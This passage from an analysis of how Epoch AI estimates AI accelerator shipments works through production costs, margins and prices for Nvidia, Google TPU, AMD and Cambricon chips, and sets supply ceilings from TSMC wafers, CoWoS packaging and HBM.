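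In the third line, the costs of the dies and the memory both have to be divided by the packaging yield, because both are lost when a package fails testing. *CarbonPATH* (2026), a cost model for chips built from several dies, adds the memory cost after this division. Doing the same for the B200 would understate its cost by $720.

Packaging yield is also the largest source of uncertainty. At a 95% yield the total cost falls to about $5,600, and at 65% it rises to $8,000. Varying the HBM price across Epoch AI's range of $14 to $17 per gigabyte changes the cost by only about $700. However, memory prices can change a lot after the estimate is made, and Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

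Nvidia's accounts provide a better test of the method. After the US government restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory, measured at production cost. Epoch AI divided that sum by its estimated cost per H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as press and analyst reports of how many were stranded. The implied cost is about $2,900 per chip. The matching chip counts are decent support for the cost model, unless whoever produced the reported number worked backward from the same write-down.

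### From cost to price

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after production costs, so:

*price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)*

A chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for $25,600 at a 75% margin and $32,000 at an 80% margin. The extra five points raise the price by a quarter because the cost is then 20% of the price instead of 25%. These two prices almost exactly match Epoch AI's cost-based price range for the B200.

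The effect on a chip count is just as large. In the quarter worked through earlier, Nvidia earned $23.2 billion from B200s. That revenue would correspond to 906,000 chips at the lower price and 725,000 at the higher one, compared with 622,000 at the middle of the range based mainly on reported prices.

The margin on a single chip can be well above Nvidia's usual 75%:

| Chip | Estimated cost | Middle price in 2025 | Implied margin |
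|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $2,900 | $11,400 | 75% |
| B200 | $6,400 | $37,200 | 83% |
| H200 | $3,480 | $25,700 | 86% |

Assuming a 75% margin for the H200 would give a price of about $13,900 and nearly double the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI's explanation for the B200 is that the other parts of Blackwell servers and racks probably earn lower margins and pull the company's average down. The chip-level margins in the table are calculated from the prices, so they can't be used to check those prices. The formula can still expose an implausible price. For instance, a B200 price of $15,000 would mean a margin of 57%, which is hard to believe for Nvidia's flagship product.

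Some bills of materials list the rack buyer's costs rather than the chipmaker's. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports a Morgan Stanley bill for a Rubin rack that lists each GPU at $55,000. That is the price the rack's buyer pays, which already includes Nvidia's profit, so entering it in the formula as a cost would produce a price of $220,000. As a price, it roughly supports the middle Rubin price of $57,000 assumed in the previous section, though the bill lists memory separately and the $55,000 may not include the GPU's own HBM.

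### How a teardown changed an estimate of Huawei's output

Outsiders disagreed about how many of Huawei's Ascend chips China could make without foreign parts. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported that TechInsights had opened several samples of the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's leading accelerator. TechInsights found logic dies from TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

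This makes Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts more important to an estimate than what Chinese factories can produce. *Huawei 910C AI chip teardown confirms foreign tech behind Nvidia rival* puts the number of TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through a shell company at nearly 3 million. Each 910C uses two dies, so that supply could make at most about 1.5 million 910Cs. The actual limit is lower because some of the dies went into the single-die 910B.

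The memory finding had a more direct effect on Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. Most of Huawei's leftover Samsung HBM didn't suit the newer Ascend 950DT, but the teardown had shown Samsung memory in the 910C, so Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would keep making the 910C until the memory ran out. Together with HBM smuggled in 2025, the stockpile would be enough for roughly 430,000 more 910Cs. Without those chips, the estimate would be about 1.1 million Ascend chips instead of 1.5 million.

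### Volume, contract prices and unusual samples

The 430,000 figure depended on an estimate of the stockpile, which a teardown can't provide because it shows what one chip contains, not how many exist. Bloomberg wrote only that the foreign parts were in "at least some" of Huawei's processors. SemiAnalysis had gone further, saying in an article quoted by TechPowerUp that TSMC had made the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs. That may well be right, but establishing it takes evidence about purchases and factory output.

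A teardown does not show prices either. A laboratory can identify the HBM in a package, but Nvidia negotiates the price with each supplier, and it depends on the volume and length of the contract. Engineers also cannot measure the yield, because the chips they buy have already passed testing. The Yole Group report therefore lists its yields as "hypotheses".

The unit taken apart may also not be typical. TechInsights found SK hynix memory in the B200 it took apart, but SemiAnalysis reports that Micron also supplies some of the B200's memory. Ahmad and Wagner bought several Huawei phones of the same model and found Samsung memory in some and Chinese memory in others.

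Suppose a second supplier provides the memory for 10% of a chip model. A laboratory that opens one chip has a 90% chance of missing that supplier, and one that opens five has a 59% chance. A laboratory would have to open 22 randomly chosen chips to have a 90% chance of finding the supplier. Few laboratories will destroy that many accelerators at tens of thousands of dollars each. Eight chips from the same server would be a poor substitute for a random sample, since they probably came from the same batch.

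## Estimating chips whose makers do not report their sales separately

The Nvidia calculation starts from revenue that comes almost entirely from accelerators, but other designers do not publish comparable figures. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it receives from Broadcom. AMD reports its accelerator sales together with its server processor sales. Cambricon publishes its unit sales, but these include small chips that are not accelerators. An estimator therefore has to separate out the accelerators before counting them, and any error in doing so carries into the total.

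### Google's spending on TPUs

Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs. Google designs the architecture of each TPU. Broadcom turns it into a design that a factory can make, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. The count is therefore:

*TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom accelerators × Google's share of that ÷ average price per TPU*

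Broadcom calls its custom accelerators XPUs. Its executives said XPUs accounted for roughly 65–70% of the company's AI chip revenue in 2024 and 2025, and networking chips for the rest. AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, so XPUs brought in $8 billion to $8.5 billion.

Meta was the other main XPU customer that year. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Epoch AI subtracts that and gets $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. If Meta spent some of the money on networking chips, Google's share of XPU revenue was a little higher.

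Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, including about $13 billion from XPUs. Assuming that Google accounted for 90% of XPU revenue puts its TPU spending at about $12 billion. Google's capital spending grew by roughly 75% that year, and scaling up its 2024 TPU spending by the same percentage gives $12 billion to $13 billion. Other analysts' estimates run from $11 billion to $13 billion. The capital spending method is the weakest because that budget also covers buildings and Nvidia chips, and the upper end of its range would account for all of Broadcom's XPU revenue, leaving none from Meta.

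The XPU share of Broadcom's AI revenue can also change quickly. VectorShift (2026), a transcript of Broadcom's June 2026 earnings call, puts networking at almost 40% of AI revenue, which leaves just over 60% for XPUs. Another transcript, StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), puts the XPU share at 73% one quarter later. AI revenue rose 54% between the two quarters, from $10.8 billion to the $16.7 billion that Broadcom (2026) reported in September, but XPU revenue rose almost 90%, from about $6.5 billion to $12.2 billion. Applying a constant 65% share to both quarters would miss much of that growth.

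The 2026 figures also help check the older ones. Tan said in September that XPU shipments had grown more than 3.5-fold in a year and networking revenue more than 2.5-fold. If by "shipments" he meant revenue, XPUs must have made up between 65% and 67% of AI revenue in the same quarter of 2025, which matches what Broadcom said at the time.

### What Google pays per TPU

Broadcom does not publish TPU prices, so Epoch AI estimates each model's production cost from a bill of materials and adds Broadcom's margin:

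| TPU | Cost to Broadcom | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

These prices include no server premium, because Broadcom sells chips to Google rather than racks. They do include HBM. Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said in September that the growing memory content of XPUs was lowering the company's margin, which would not happen if customers bought the HBM themselves. CRN wrote after the same call that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers, but that presumably refers to the other memory in a server.

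Epoch AI assumes a gross margin of 50–65% on Broadcom's custom chips. In early 2024, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, suggested that these chips could earn about the same gross margin as the rest of the company, then around 75%, but in 2025 Broadcom repeatedly said that the chips' margins were lower. UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45–50%.

Broadcom's latest accounts allow a rough test of Epoch AI's range for XPU margins. The gross margin of Broadcom's whole semiconductor business was 67% in the quarter ended August 2, 2026. (Thuener said 76% in the prepared remarks but corrected it later in the call.) XPUs brought in $12.2 billion of that business's $20.8 billion in revenue. If its other products had a gross margin of 75–85%, XPUs had one of 54–61%, which is well within that range. The 75–85% figure is an assumption, but Broadcom describes its AI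 networking margins as "very rich".

Outside price estimates mostly agree with the table. One research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000. Estimates for the v7 differ more. The same firm put it at $8,000, while the news site The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst $13,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more v7s than at $12,000.

### One quarter of TPUs

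Converge Digest reports that Broadcom's AI revenue was $5.2 billion in the quarter ended August 3, 2025. If XPUs made up 65% of that and Google bought 90% of them, Google spent $3.04 billion on them. The estimate still needs a breakdown of which TPUs Google bought.

Neither company publishes the mix of TPU models, so Epoch AI infers it from product announcements and conversations with experts. Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters, but TPU production tends to switch quickly from one model to the next. This applies to the small chips for running models, such as the v5e and v6e, while larger training chips, such as the v5p and v7, are made alongside them. Google's announcements roughly indicate the dates, but production can start earlier. For example, Broadcom was making the v5e in meaningful volume several months before Google previewed it in August 2023.

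By mid-2025 the main product was the v6e, with some v5ps and perhaps the first v7s. Suppose that v5ps were 20% of the chips:

| v7's share of chips | v6e's share | Average price | TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | $4,480 | 679,000 |
| 10% | 70% | $5,270 | 577,000 |
| 30% | 50% | $6,850 | 444,000 |

The v7 went into production in the second half of 2025, and only the last five weeks of this quarter fall in that period, so the first two rows are more plausible than the third. Still, a 10-point error in the v7's share changes the count by about 15%, while a 5-point error in Google's share of XPU revenue changes it by less than 6%.

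The fast switches also make the conversion to calendar quarters less reliable for TPUs. The same conversion misplaced some of Nvidia's H20s. About 63% of this quarter's days fell before July, so spreading the quarter's chips evenly across its days would put some v7s in May and June, before production had started.

### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumed product mix and margins after feedback from experts. It had assumed that old TPU models stayed in production for too long. The new version removed the v3, had v5e production start earlier and end by late 2024, and made the v6e dominant by the first quarter of 2025. These changes raised the estimates of computing power by 36% and the number of chips by only 5%.

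The prices explain most of this difference. At the median prices, $1 billion buys 370,000 v5es or 244,000 v6es. A v5e has a fifth of an H100's computing power and a v6e has roughly nine-tenths, so the v5es are equivalent to 74,000 H100s and the v6es to about 220,000. Moving spending from the v5e to the v6e triples the computing power and reduces the number of chips by a third.

The new margins had the opposite effect and raised the chip count. Epoch AI lowered its range for fiscal 2023 from 65–75% to 55–70%. At the midpoints, this makes each chip 20% cheaper, so the same spending buys 25% more of them. For later years it lowered the top of the range from 70% to 65%, which adds about 6% to the count. The changes to the mix and the margins largely canceled out, so the total changed little even though both corrections were large.

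A wrong mix sometimes distorts the chip count more than the computing power. The v6e and v7 cost roughly $4,500 and $5,200 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $13,500 for the v5e. Confusing a v6e with a v7 therefore changes the estimated number of chips substantially but has little effect on their total computing power.

### Outside customers and a second supplier

Since 2026, an estimator can no longer assume that Google owns every TPU that Broadcom ships. Tan said in September that Broadcom had delivered v7s "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google", and he expected Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027. A count of Google's chips should therefore exclude Anthropic's purchases, although a count of all TPUs should include them.

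Google has also begun selling TPUs itself. According to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of Alphabet's July earnings call, these sales will be a small part of revenue in 2026 and a much larger part in 2027. Each of these chips can be recorded as revenue twice, first when Broadcom sells it and again when Google sells it. An estimator should count the chip at the first sale and use the second only to work out who owns it.

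The two sales also have very different prices. Morgan Stanley, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* (2026), expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 for $84 billion, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. An analyst on Broadcom's September call calculated that Broadcom earns $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, including networking. Google's price is higher because it covers complete systems and Google's own profit. Dividing Google's TPU revenue by the $12,000 it pays Broadcom per v7 would therefore give more than twice the true number of chips.

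Broadcom's revenue no longer covers every TPU model either. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is working with Google on the v8t, while Broadcom supplies the v8i. Broadcom was shipping the v8i by September and said it was ahead of MediaTek, so leaving out the v8t probably doesn't affect counts up to that point. Later counts need a separate estimate for the v8t.

Google and Anthropic's combined share of XPU revenue is also becoming harder to estimate as Broadcom ramps up chips for OpenAI and Meta. HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. If TPUs made up 78–95% of the $12.2 billion in the quarter ended August 2, and their average price was still $12,000, Broadcom shipped between 790,000 and 970,000 TPUs. Josh You's estimate for the third quarter, roughly 800,000, is at the low end of this range. A higher average price could explain that, since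 memory has become more expensive and the v8i has more of it than the v7. Each $1,000 increase in the average price lowers the estimate by about 8%.

### Separating AMD's accelerators from its processors

AMD's data-center revenue includes sales of both Instinct accelerators and EPYC server CPUs, and for most quarters the company does not say how much came from each. It did disclose that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that sales of the MI300, its main accelerator at the time, exceeded $1 billion in the second quarter of that year.

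Epoch AI assumes a rising curve for the other quarters of 2024, with $0.7 billion in the first, $1.5 billion in the third and $1.8 billion in the fourth. The estimates for individual quarters could be far off, but the annual total limits the overall error because overestimating one quarter means underestimating another.

The prices come mostly from press and analyst reports:

| Accelerator | Price range | Notes |
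|---|---|---|
| MI250X | $8,000–12,000 | Older model, small share of sales in early 2024 |
| MI300A | $6,000–7,500 | Calculated from the cost of the El Capitan supercomputer |
| MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 |
| MI325X | $10,000–20,000 | Weak demand, probably large discounts |
| MI350X | $22,000–25,000 | Launched in mid-2025 |
| MI355X | $25,000–30,000 | Faster version of the MI350X |

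These figures allow a rough count for 2024. El Capitan used about 44,500 MI300As, which at $6,750 each account for $0.3 billion. If the remaining $4.7 billion came entirely from MI300Xs, AMD sold between 313,000 and 470,000 of them, for a total of 360,000 to 515,000 accelerators. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about whether the typical customer paid Microsoft's price or 50% more.

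AMD's Instinct revenue becomes harder to estimate in 2025. In April, US export controls stopped AMD from selling its MI308 to China, and the MI325X sold poorly. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct's share of AMD's data-center revenue fell from nearly half at the end of 2024 to 25–40% in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered when the MI350 series arrived. For the third quarter, it gives the share as 35–50% in one place and 40–53% in another. Data-center revenue was $4.34 billion that quarter, so the two ranges together put Instinct revenue between $1.5 billion and $2.3 billion. The third-quarter estimate needs no separate line for China, because AMD (2025) stated that its results included no revenue from MI308 shipments there.

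If the MI350 series made up 70% of Instinct revenue at an average of $25,000 per chip, and MI325Xs at $14,100 made up the rest, then revenue of $2 billion corresponds to about 98,000 chips. The full revenue range gives between 74,000 and 118,000. At $2 billion, the count rises to 111,000 if the MI350 series brought in half of the revenue and falls to 80,000 if it brought in all of it.

The 70% here is a share of revenue, so the estimator divides each model's revenue by that model's price. The TPU shares were shares of chips, so that calculation used an average price. Confusing the two kinds of share can cause a serious error. For example, $3.04 billion would buy Google 378,000 chips if it bought equal numbers of v6es and v7s, but 497,000 if it spent equal amounts on each.

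Epoch AI's written methodology for its AMD figures describes prices as uniformly distributed within each range. According to its changelog, the code has used a log-normal distribution since January 2026, which barely changed the results.

### What AMD disclosed in 2026

AMD (2026) reported in August that its second-quarter data-center revenue had more than doubled in a year, although the year-earlier quarter was the one that export controls had hit hardest. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports third-quarter data-center revenue of $8.5 billion. AMD had begun shipping its new MI455X accelerator in volume, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled.

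Kovar gives no dollar figure for Instinct, but the growth rates set an upper limit. Data-center revenue grew 97%, so if EPYC revenue more than doubled, Instinct revenue must have grown by less than 97%. Subtracting Epoch AI's central range for Instinct in the third quarter of 2025, $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion, from that quarter's data-center revenue leaves $1.9 billion to $2.6 billion for EPYC. Subtracting twice that EPYC revenue from the $8.5 billion that data-center revenue grew to leaves at most $3.2 billion to $4.6 billion for Instinct. If the average accelerator sold for at least $25,000, AMD shipped no more than 130,000 to 185,000 of them.

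This limit depends on the uncertain 2025 split, so one new disclosure of Instinct's annual revenue would improve the estimates for both years. Prices have also become harder to interpret because AMD's partners are starting to sell the MI455X in Helios, a complete rack that also contains AMD's processors. A reported price per rack therefore needs the same kind of correction as an Nvidia rack price.

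### Cambricon's unit counts

According to its annual report, Cambricon produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436 in 2025, across all its product lines. Almost all its revenue comes from one accelerator, the Siyuan 590, but the unit totals also include edge chips, which are small processors for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI uses revenue to exclude the edge chips from the total.

The first step is to estimate the price of an edge chip from 2024 figures. According to Cambricon's annual report, production grew 409.84% and unit sales grew 201.57% in 2025, so the company produced about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 38,900. Epoch AI treats the 25,000 as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,900 as edge chips. Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip. In 2025 it fell to 3.39 million yuan, which at the same price means about 7,200 chips. Subtracting these from the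 117,436 units sold in 2025 leaves about 110,200 accelerators.

This compares production with sales, which is risky. If the production figure includes edge chips, fewer than 25,000 of the units were accelerators. Some of the 13,900 might also have been old stock rather than edge chips. The 25,000 figure does have decent outside support. Independent estimates put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. Cambricon's largest customer, widely believed to be TikTok's owner ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips, which is a similar share (80%) of 25,000.

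Edge chips have little effect on the estimate of Cambricon's accelerator sales for 2025. If Cambricon sold no edge chips, it sold 117,400 accelerators. If its edge chips sold for half the price Epoch AI assumes, it sold twice as many of them and 103,000 accelerators. Both accelerator figures are within 7% of the central estimate.

Cambricon also sells complete servers, so a "unit" could in principle be a server with eight accelerators. The implied price suggests that it is a single chip. Dividing the 6.48 billion yuan of data-center revenue by 110,200 units gives about 58,800 yuan, or $8,500, per unit. In September 2025, the reported market price of a Siyuan 590 was 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. The implied price is slightly below that range, which is consistent with discounts for large customers, and far too low for an eight-chip server.

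In 2024 the implied price was only about 46,600 yuan. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance got a steep discount as nearly the only buyer of an unproven chip, and that demand rose after the United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI divides the 2025 chips among quarters in proportion to revenue. If the price was still rising during the year, this method puts too many chips in the later quarters.

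Cambricon's unit count also provides a check on the revenue method. Dividing the company's revenue by the middle of the reported market prices gives about 93,500 chips, which is 15% too low. Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate was too low by the same percentage. These are only two cases, but reported prices probably tend to be higher than what the largest buyers pay, which makes counts based on them too low.

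The computing power is less certain than the number of chips. Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590 at 0.26 of an H100, based on a report of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Other reports give 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would make the chip 0.35 of an H100 if it is twice as fast at 8 bits, as many accelerators are. At the lower rating, Cambricon's 2025 sales come to about 29,000 H100-equivalents. By You's estimate, Broadcom shipped that much TPU computing power every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

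Bloomberg has reported that Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips. The target is more than four times the 2025 figure, and meeting it depends on how many chips SMIC can make, so shipment counts should exclude it until Cambricon publishes its next annual report.

### The largest source of error in each estimate

The ranges below vary only the input named and hold everything else at the values used above.

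| Estimate | Starting figure | Input that dominates the error | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs, quarter ended August 3, 2025 | Broadcom's AI chip revenue | Mix of TPU models (v7 at 0–30% of chips) | 444,000–679,000 |
| AMD Instinct, third quarter of 2025 | AMD's data-center revenue | Division of revenue between Instinct and EPYC | 74,000–118,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 2025 | Cambricon's unit sales | Number of edge chips | 103,000–117,000 |

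## Checking counts against wafer, packaging and memory supply

Almost every accelerator in the counts above contains logic dies and HBM and used some of TSMC's packaging capacity. Chip designers cannot make more accelerators than the scarcest of these inputs allows, so estimating the supply of each gives an upper limit on the count. This limit is based mostly on suppliers' figures rather than Nvidia's accounts, which is useful now that US regulators are reportedly examining those accounts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, the inquiry is at an early stage and its focus is unclear.

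### What each chip uses

Epoch AI converts chips into inputs with three formulas:

*logic wafers = packages × dies per package ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)*

*CoWoS wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)*

*HBM spending = packages × gigabytes per package × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield*

A million B200s take about 68,000 logic wafers, 78,000 CoWoS wafers and $3.6 billion of HBM, given the wafer counts and prices from the teardown section and a packaging yield of 80%. Dividing the available supply of each input by the amount one chip uses gives the maximum number of chips that input allows, and the lowest of the three maximums is the limit on production.

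### Estimating the three supplies

The estimator counts logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing generation by the price of a wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometer wafers, which at $20,000 each comes to 400,000 wafers. It earned another $10.1 billion from the 5-nanometer family, which includes the 4-nanometer process used for Hopper and Blackwell. At $17,500 each, that is 576,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for these generations, so it divides both wafer counts by 0.9 to get a global total. For all of 2025, this method gives 3.4 million wafers for TSMC and 3.8 million for the world.

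The wafer price is the weakest input to this estimate. Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000 per 3-nanometer wafer gives a fourth-quarter count of 364,000 to 471,000. SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer shipments in 2025 add up to 1.19 million wafers, 7% below Epoch AI's 1.28 million, so the average price may have been a little above $20,000.

For CoWoS, Epoch AI uses analysts' year-end capacity figures of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025. A straight line between the two midpoints averages 53,750 a month, or 645,000 wafers over 2025. The low ends give 600,000 and the high ends 690,000. Multiplying the 2025 year-end midpoint by 12 would give 840,000, which is 30% too many because the factories reached that rate only in December.

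SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market in a given quarter by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share. Micron's HBM revenue, for example, was nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025. If Micron had 21% of the market, the whole market was about $9.5 billion, which is Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter. A share of 19% would make it $10.5 billion, and 23% would make it $8.7 billion.

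The shares come from the research firm Counterpoint, and other analysts publish different ones, so the quarterly totals are uncertain. The annual totals are more reliable because they are close to other estimates. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025. Micron has put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025.

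### Allowing for manufacturing time

Chips sold in one quarter often used inputs from the quarter before. Epoch AI estimates that logic is used about 10 weeks before the sale (plausible range 8 to 14), and packaging and HBM about 8 weeks before (6 to 10 for packaging, 8 to 16 for HBM). Its model therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and HBM for a quarter's sales, and 10/13 (77%) of the logic, to the previous quarter.

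Each lag has to start at the stage that the supply figure measures. TSMC's revenue covers finished wafers, so the logic lag starts when the wafer is finished rather than when production begins. CoWoS figures measure the capacity of the packaging line, so the packaging lag starts when the chip enters that line. Epoch AI used a logic lag of 16 weeks in an earlier version of its model.

Nvidia's fiscal 2026 ran from January 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026. The packaging and memory for that year's sales were supplied about eight weeks earlier, from roughly the start of December 2024 to the end of November 2025. In that period TSMC had capacity for about 613,000 CoWoS wafers, 5% less than in calendar 2025 because supply was growing quickly, and the HBM market was worth about $33.9 billion.

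### Chips made but not sold

Some chips use wafers and memory but bring in no revenue for a long time. The estimator has to add them to the chips sold before comparing demand with supply. Evidence of these chips comes from inventories and write-downs.

Nvidia (2026) reported these inventories:

| | January 25, 2026 | July 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
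| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion |

Only the finished goods in Nvidia's inventory are complete chips. Work in process includes bare logic dies as well as chips already in packaging, and Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the unfinished chips have reached the packaging stage. For raw materials, it assumes that 30–70% of the GPU-related amount is HBM. Nvidia's total inventory rose by almost half in six months while its finished goods fell by 22%, so the increase was in raw materials and work in process, not unsold accelerators. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the latest increase to preparations for Rubin.

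As with the H20 write-down, the estimator converts the value of finished goods into a number of chips by dividing by production cost. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. At a production cost of $3,480 each, they account for $2.4 billion of January's finished goods. If 75% of the remaining $6.3 billion was data-center GPUs, mostly B300s, costing about $7,900 each on average, Nvidia also had roughly 600,000 finished Blackwells. Dividing by the $39,400 selling price instead would give only 120,000.

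Nvidia probably sold most of those Blackwells within a few months, so they also appear in the next quarter's revenue. An estimator who has already included that quarter's sales, shifted back by eight weeks, would count the chips twice by adding the inventory. Epoch AI leaves out AMD's work in process for this reason. The H200s are different because some had been in stock for much longer. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 45% of them in the third quarter of 2025 and 37% before that, though it has little direct evidence for the dates.

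The H20s that Nvidia could not sell because of export controls must also be added. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for them, of which $1.9 billion covered inventory. Most of the rest probably covered parts it had agreed to buy, since it recorded about $3 billion for excess purchase obligations in the same quarter. Only the inventory portion can be converted into chips, which gives the 600,000 to 700,000 units mentioned earlier. Dividing the whole charge by the cost of an H20 would give more than 1.5 million.

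AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308X accelerators in 2025, then reversed $360 million of that when it received export licenses and sold some of the chips. The sold chips appear in both the write-down and AMD's later revenue, so Epoch AI removes them from the sales figures to avoid counting them twice.

### A ceiling for Nvidia in 2025

The calculation below finds the most Blackwells Nvidia could have sold in fiscal 2026. It starts with the supply from December 2024 to November 2025 and subtracts what other designers used. According to figures quoted by Epoch AI, the industry site SemiWiki puts AMD at 8% of CoWoS demand and Google at 13%. Epoch AI's own results imply about 7% for Amazon, which leaves at most 72% for Nvidia. For HBM, the market researcher TrendForce estimates 10% for AMD, 9% for Google and 8% for Amazon, which leaves at most 73%.

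The next step is to subtract what Nvidia used for Hopper-generation chips. By the earlier count, it sold about 610,000 of them in the April 2025 quarter. The 700,000 H200s in stock and about 490,000 of the stranded H20s also went through packaging during this period. TSMC had packaged the other H20s before December. That makes 1.8 million Hopper-generation chips.

| | CoWoS | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Total supply | 613,000 wafers | $33.9 billion |
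| Left after AMD, Google and Amazon | 441,000 wafers | $24.7 billion |
| Used for 1.8 million Hopper-generation chips | 66,000 wafers | $3.3 billion |
| Left for Blackwell | 375,000 wafers | $21.4 billion |
| Needed per Blackwell | 0.078 wafers | $4,500 |
| Most Blackwells possible | 4.80 million | 4.76 million |

The last two rows assume a packaging yield of 80%, an HBM price of $15 per gigabyte, and equal numbers of B200s and B300s. Memory needs depend on that mix, because a B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and a B200 has 192. If every Blackwell had been a B300, the HBM ceiling would have been about 4.0 million.

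For comparison, Nvidia's compute revenue for the year was about $162 billion. It earned $111.0 billion in the first three quarters and roughly $51 billion in the fourth, calculated from the next quarter's 18% growth. Subtracting 3% for software and cloud, and the $9.9 billion of Hopper sales in the April quarter, leaves $147 billion. If all of that came from Blackwells, Nvidia sold 3.7 million of them at Epoch AI's average price of $39,400, or 4.5 million at the $33,000 implied by Huang's disclosure. Both counts are slightly too high because Nvidia still sold some Hoppers later in the year.

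Both counts are also below the ceilings, so the ceilings don't determine which price is right, but they do make much lower prices unlikely. The $25,600 price estimated earlier by applying a 75% margin to the B200's production cost would imply 5.8 million Blackwells, a million more than either ceiling. The average price would have to be at least $31,000 to keep the count within the ceilings.

This lower limit on the price depends on the inputs. The packaging ceiling is 4.4 million at the low end of the CoWoS capacity figures and 5.2 million at the high end. The memory ceiling is 4.1 million if HBM cost $17 per gigabyte and 5.2 million if it cost $14. Packaging yield matters more and affects both ceilings, which fall to 3.9 million at a 65% yield and rise to about 5.7 million at 95%. If Nvidia sold close to 4.5 million Blackwells, the average yield must have been well above 65%. That is plausible,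 since a design change had fixed Blackwell's early packaging problems by late 2024.

Logic wafer supply was far from limiting Blackwell production. TSMC's 2.2 million 5-nanometer-family wafers would have been enough for more than 30 million Blackwells if Nvidia could have bought them all.

### How much of the supply AI chips used

Epoch AI does the calculation in the other direction. It starts with its chip counts, adds unsold chips, and calculates what percentage of each supply the four largest US designers used:

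| Input | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 90% | 45.6% | 69.3% |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| Advanced logic | 10% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

For Nvidia in 2025, these shares correspond to 377,000 CoWoS wafers and $24.3 billion of HBM. Other analysts get similar results. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%.

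The 87% estimate for CoWoS replaces Epoch AI's earlier estimate of over 90%. Part of the difference comes from the supply figure. Epoch AI previously compared Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon's use with a supply of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers from a time-shifted period. It now uses the full calendar year's supply and shifts the timing of the chip counts instead. The estimate for logic also fell, from 12% to 10%.

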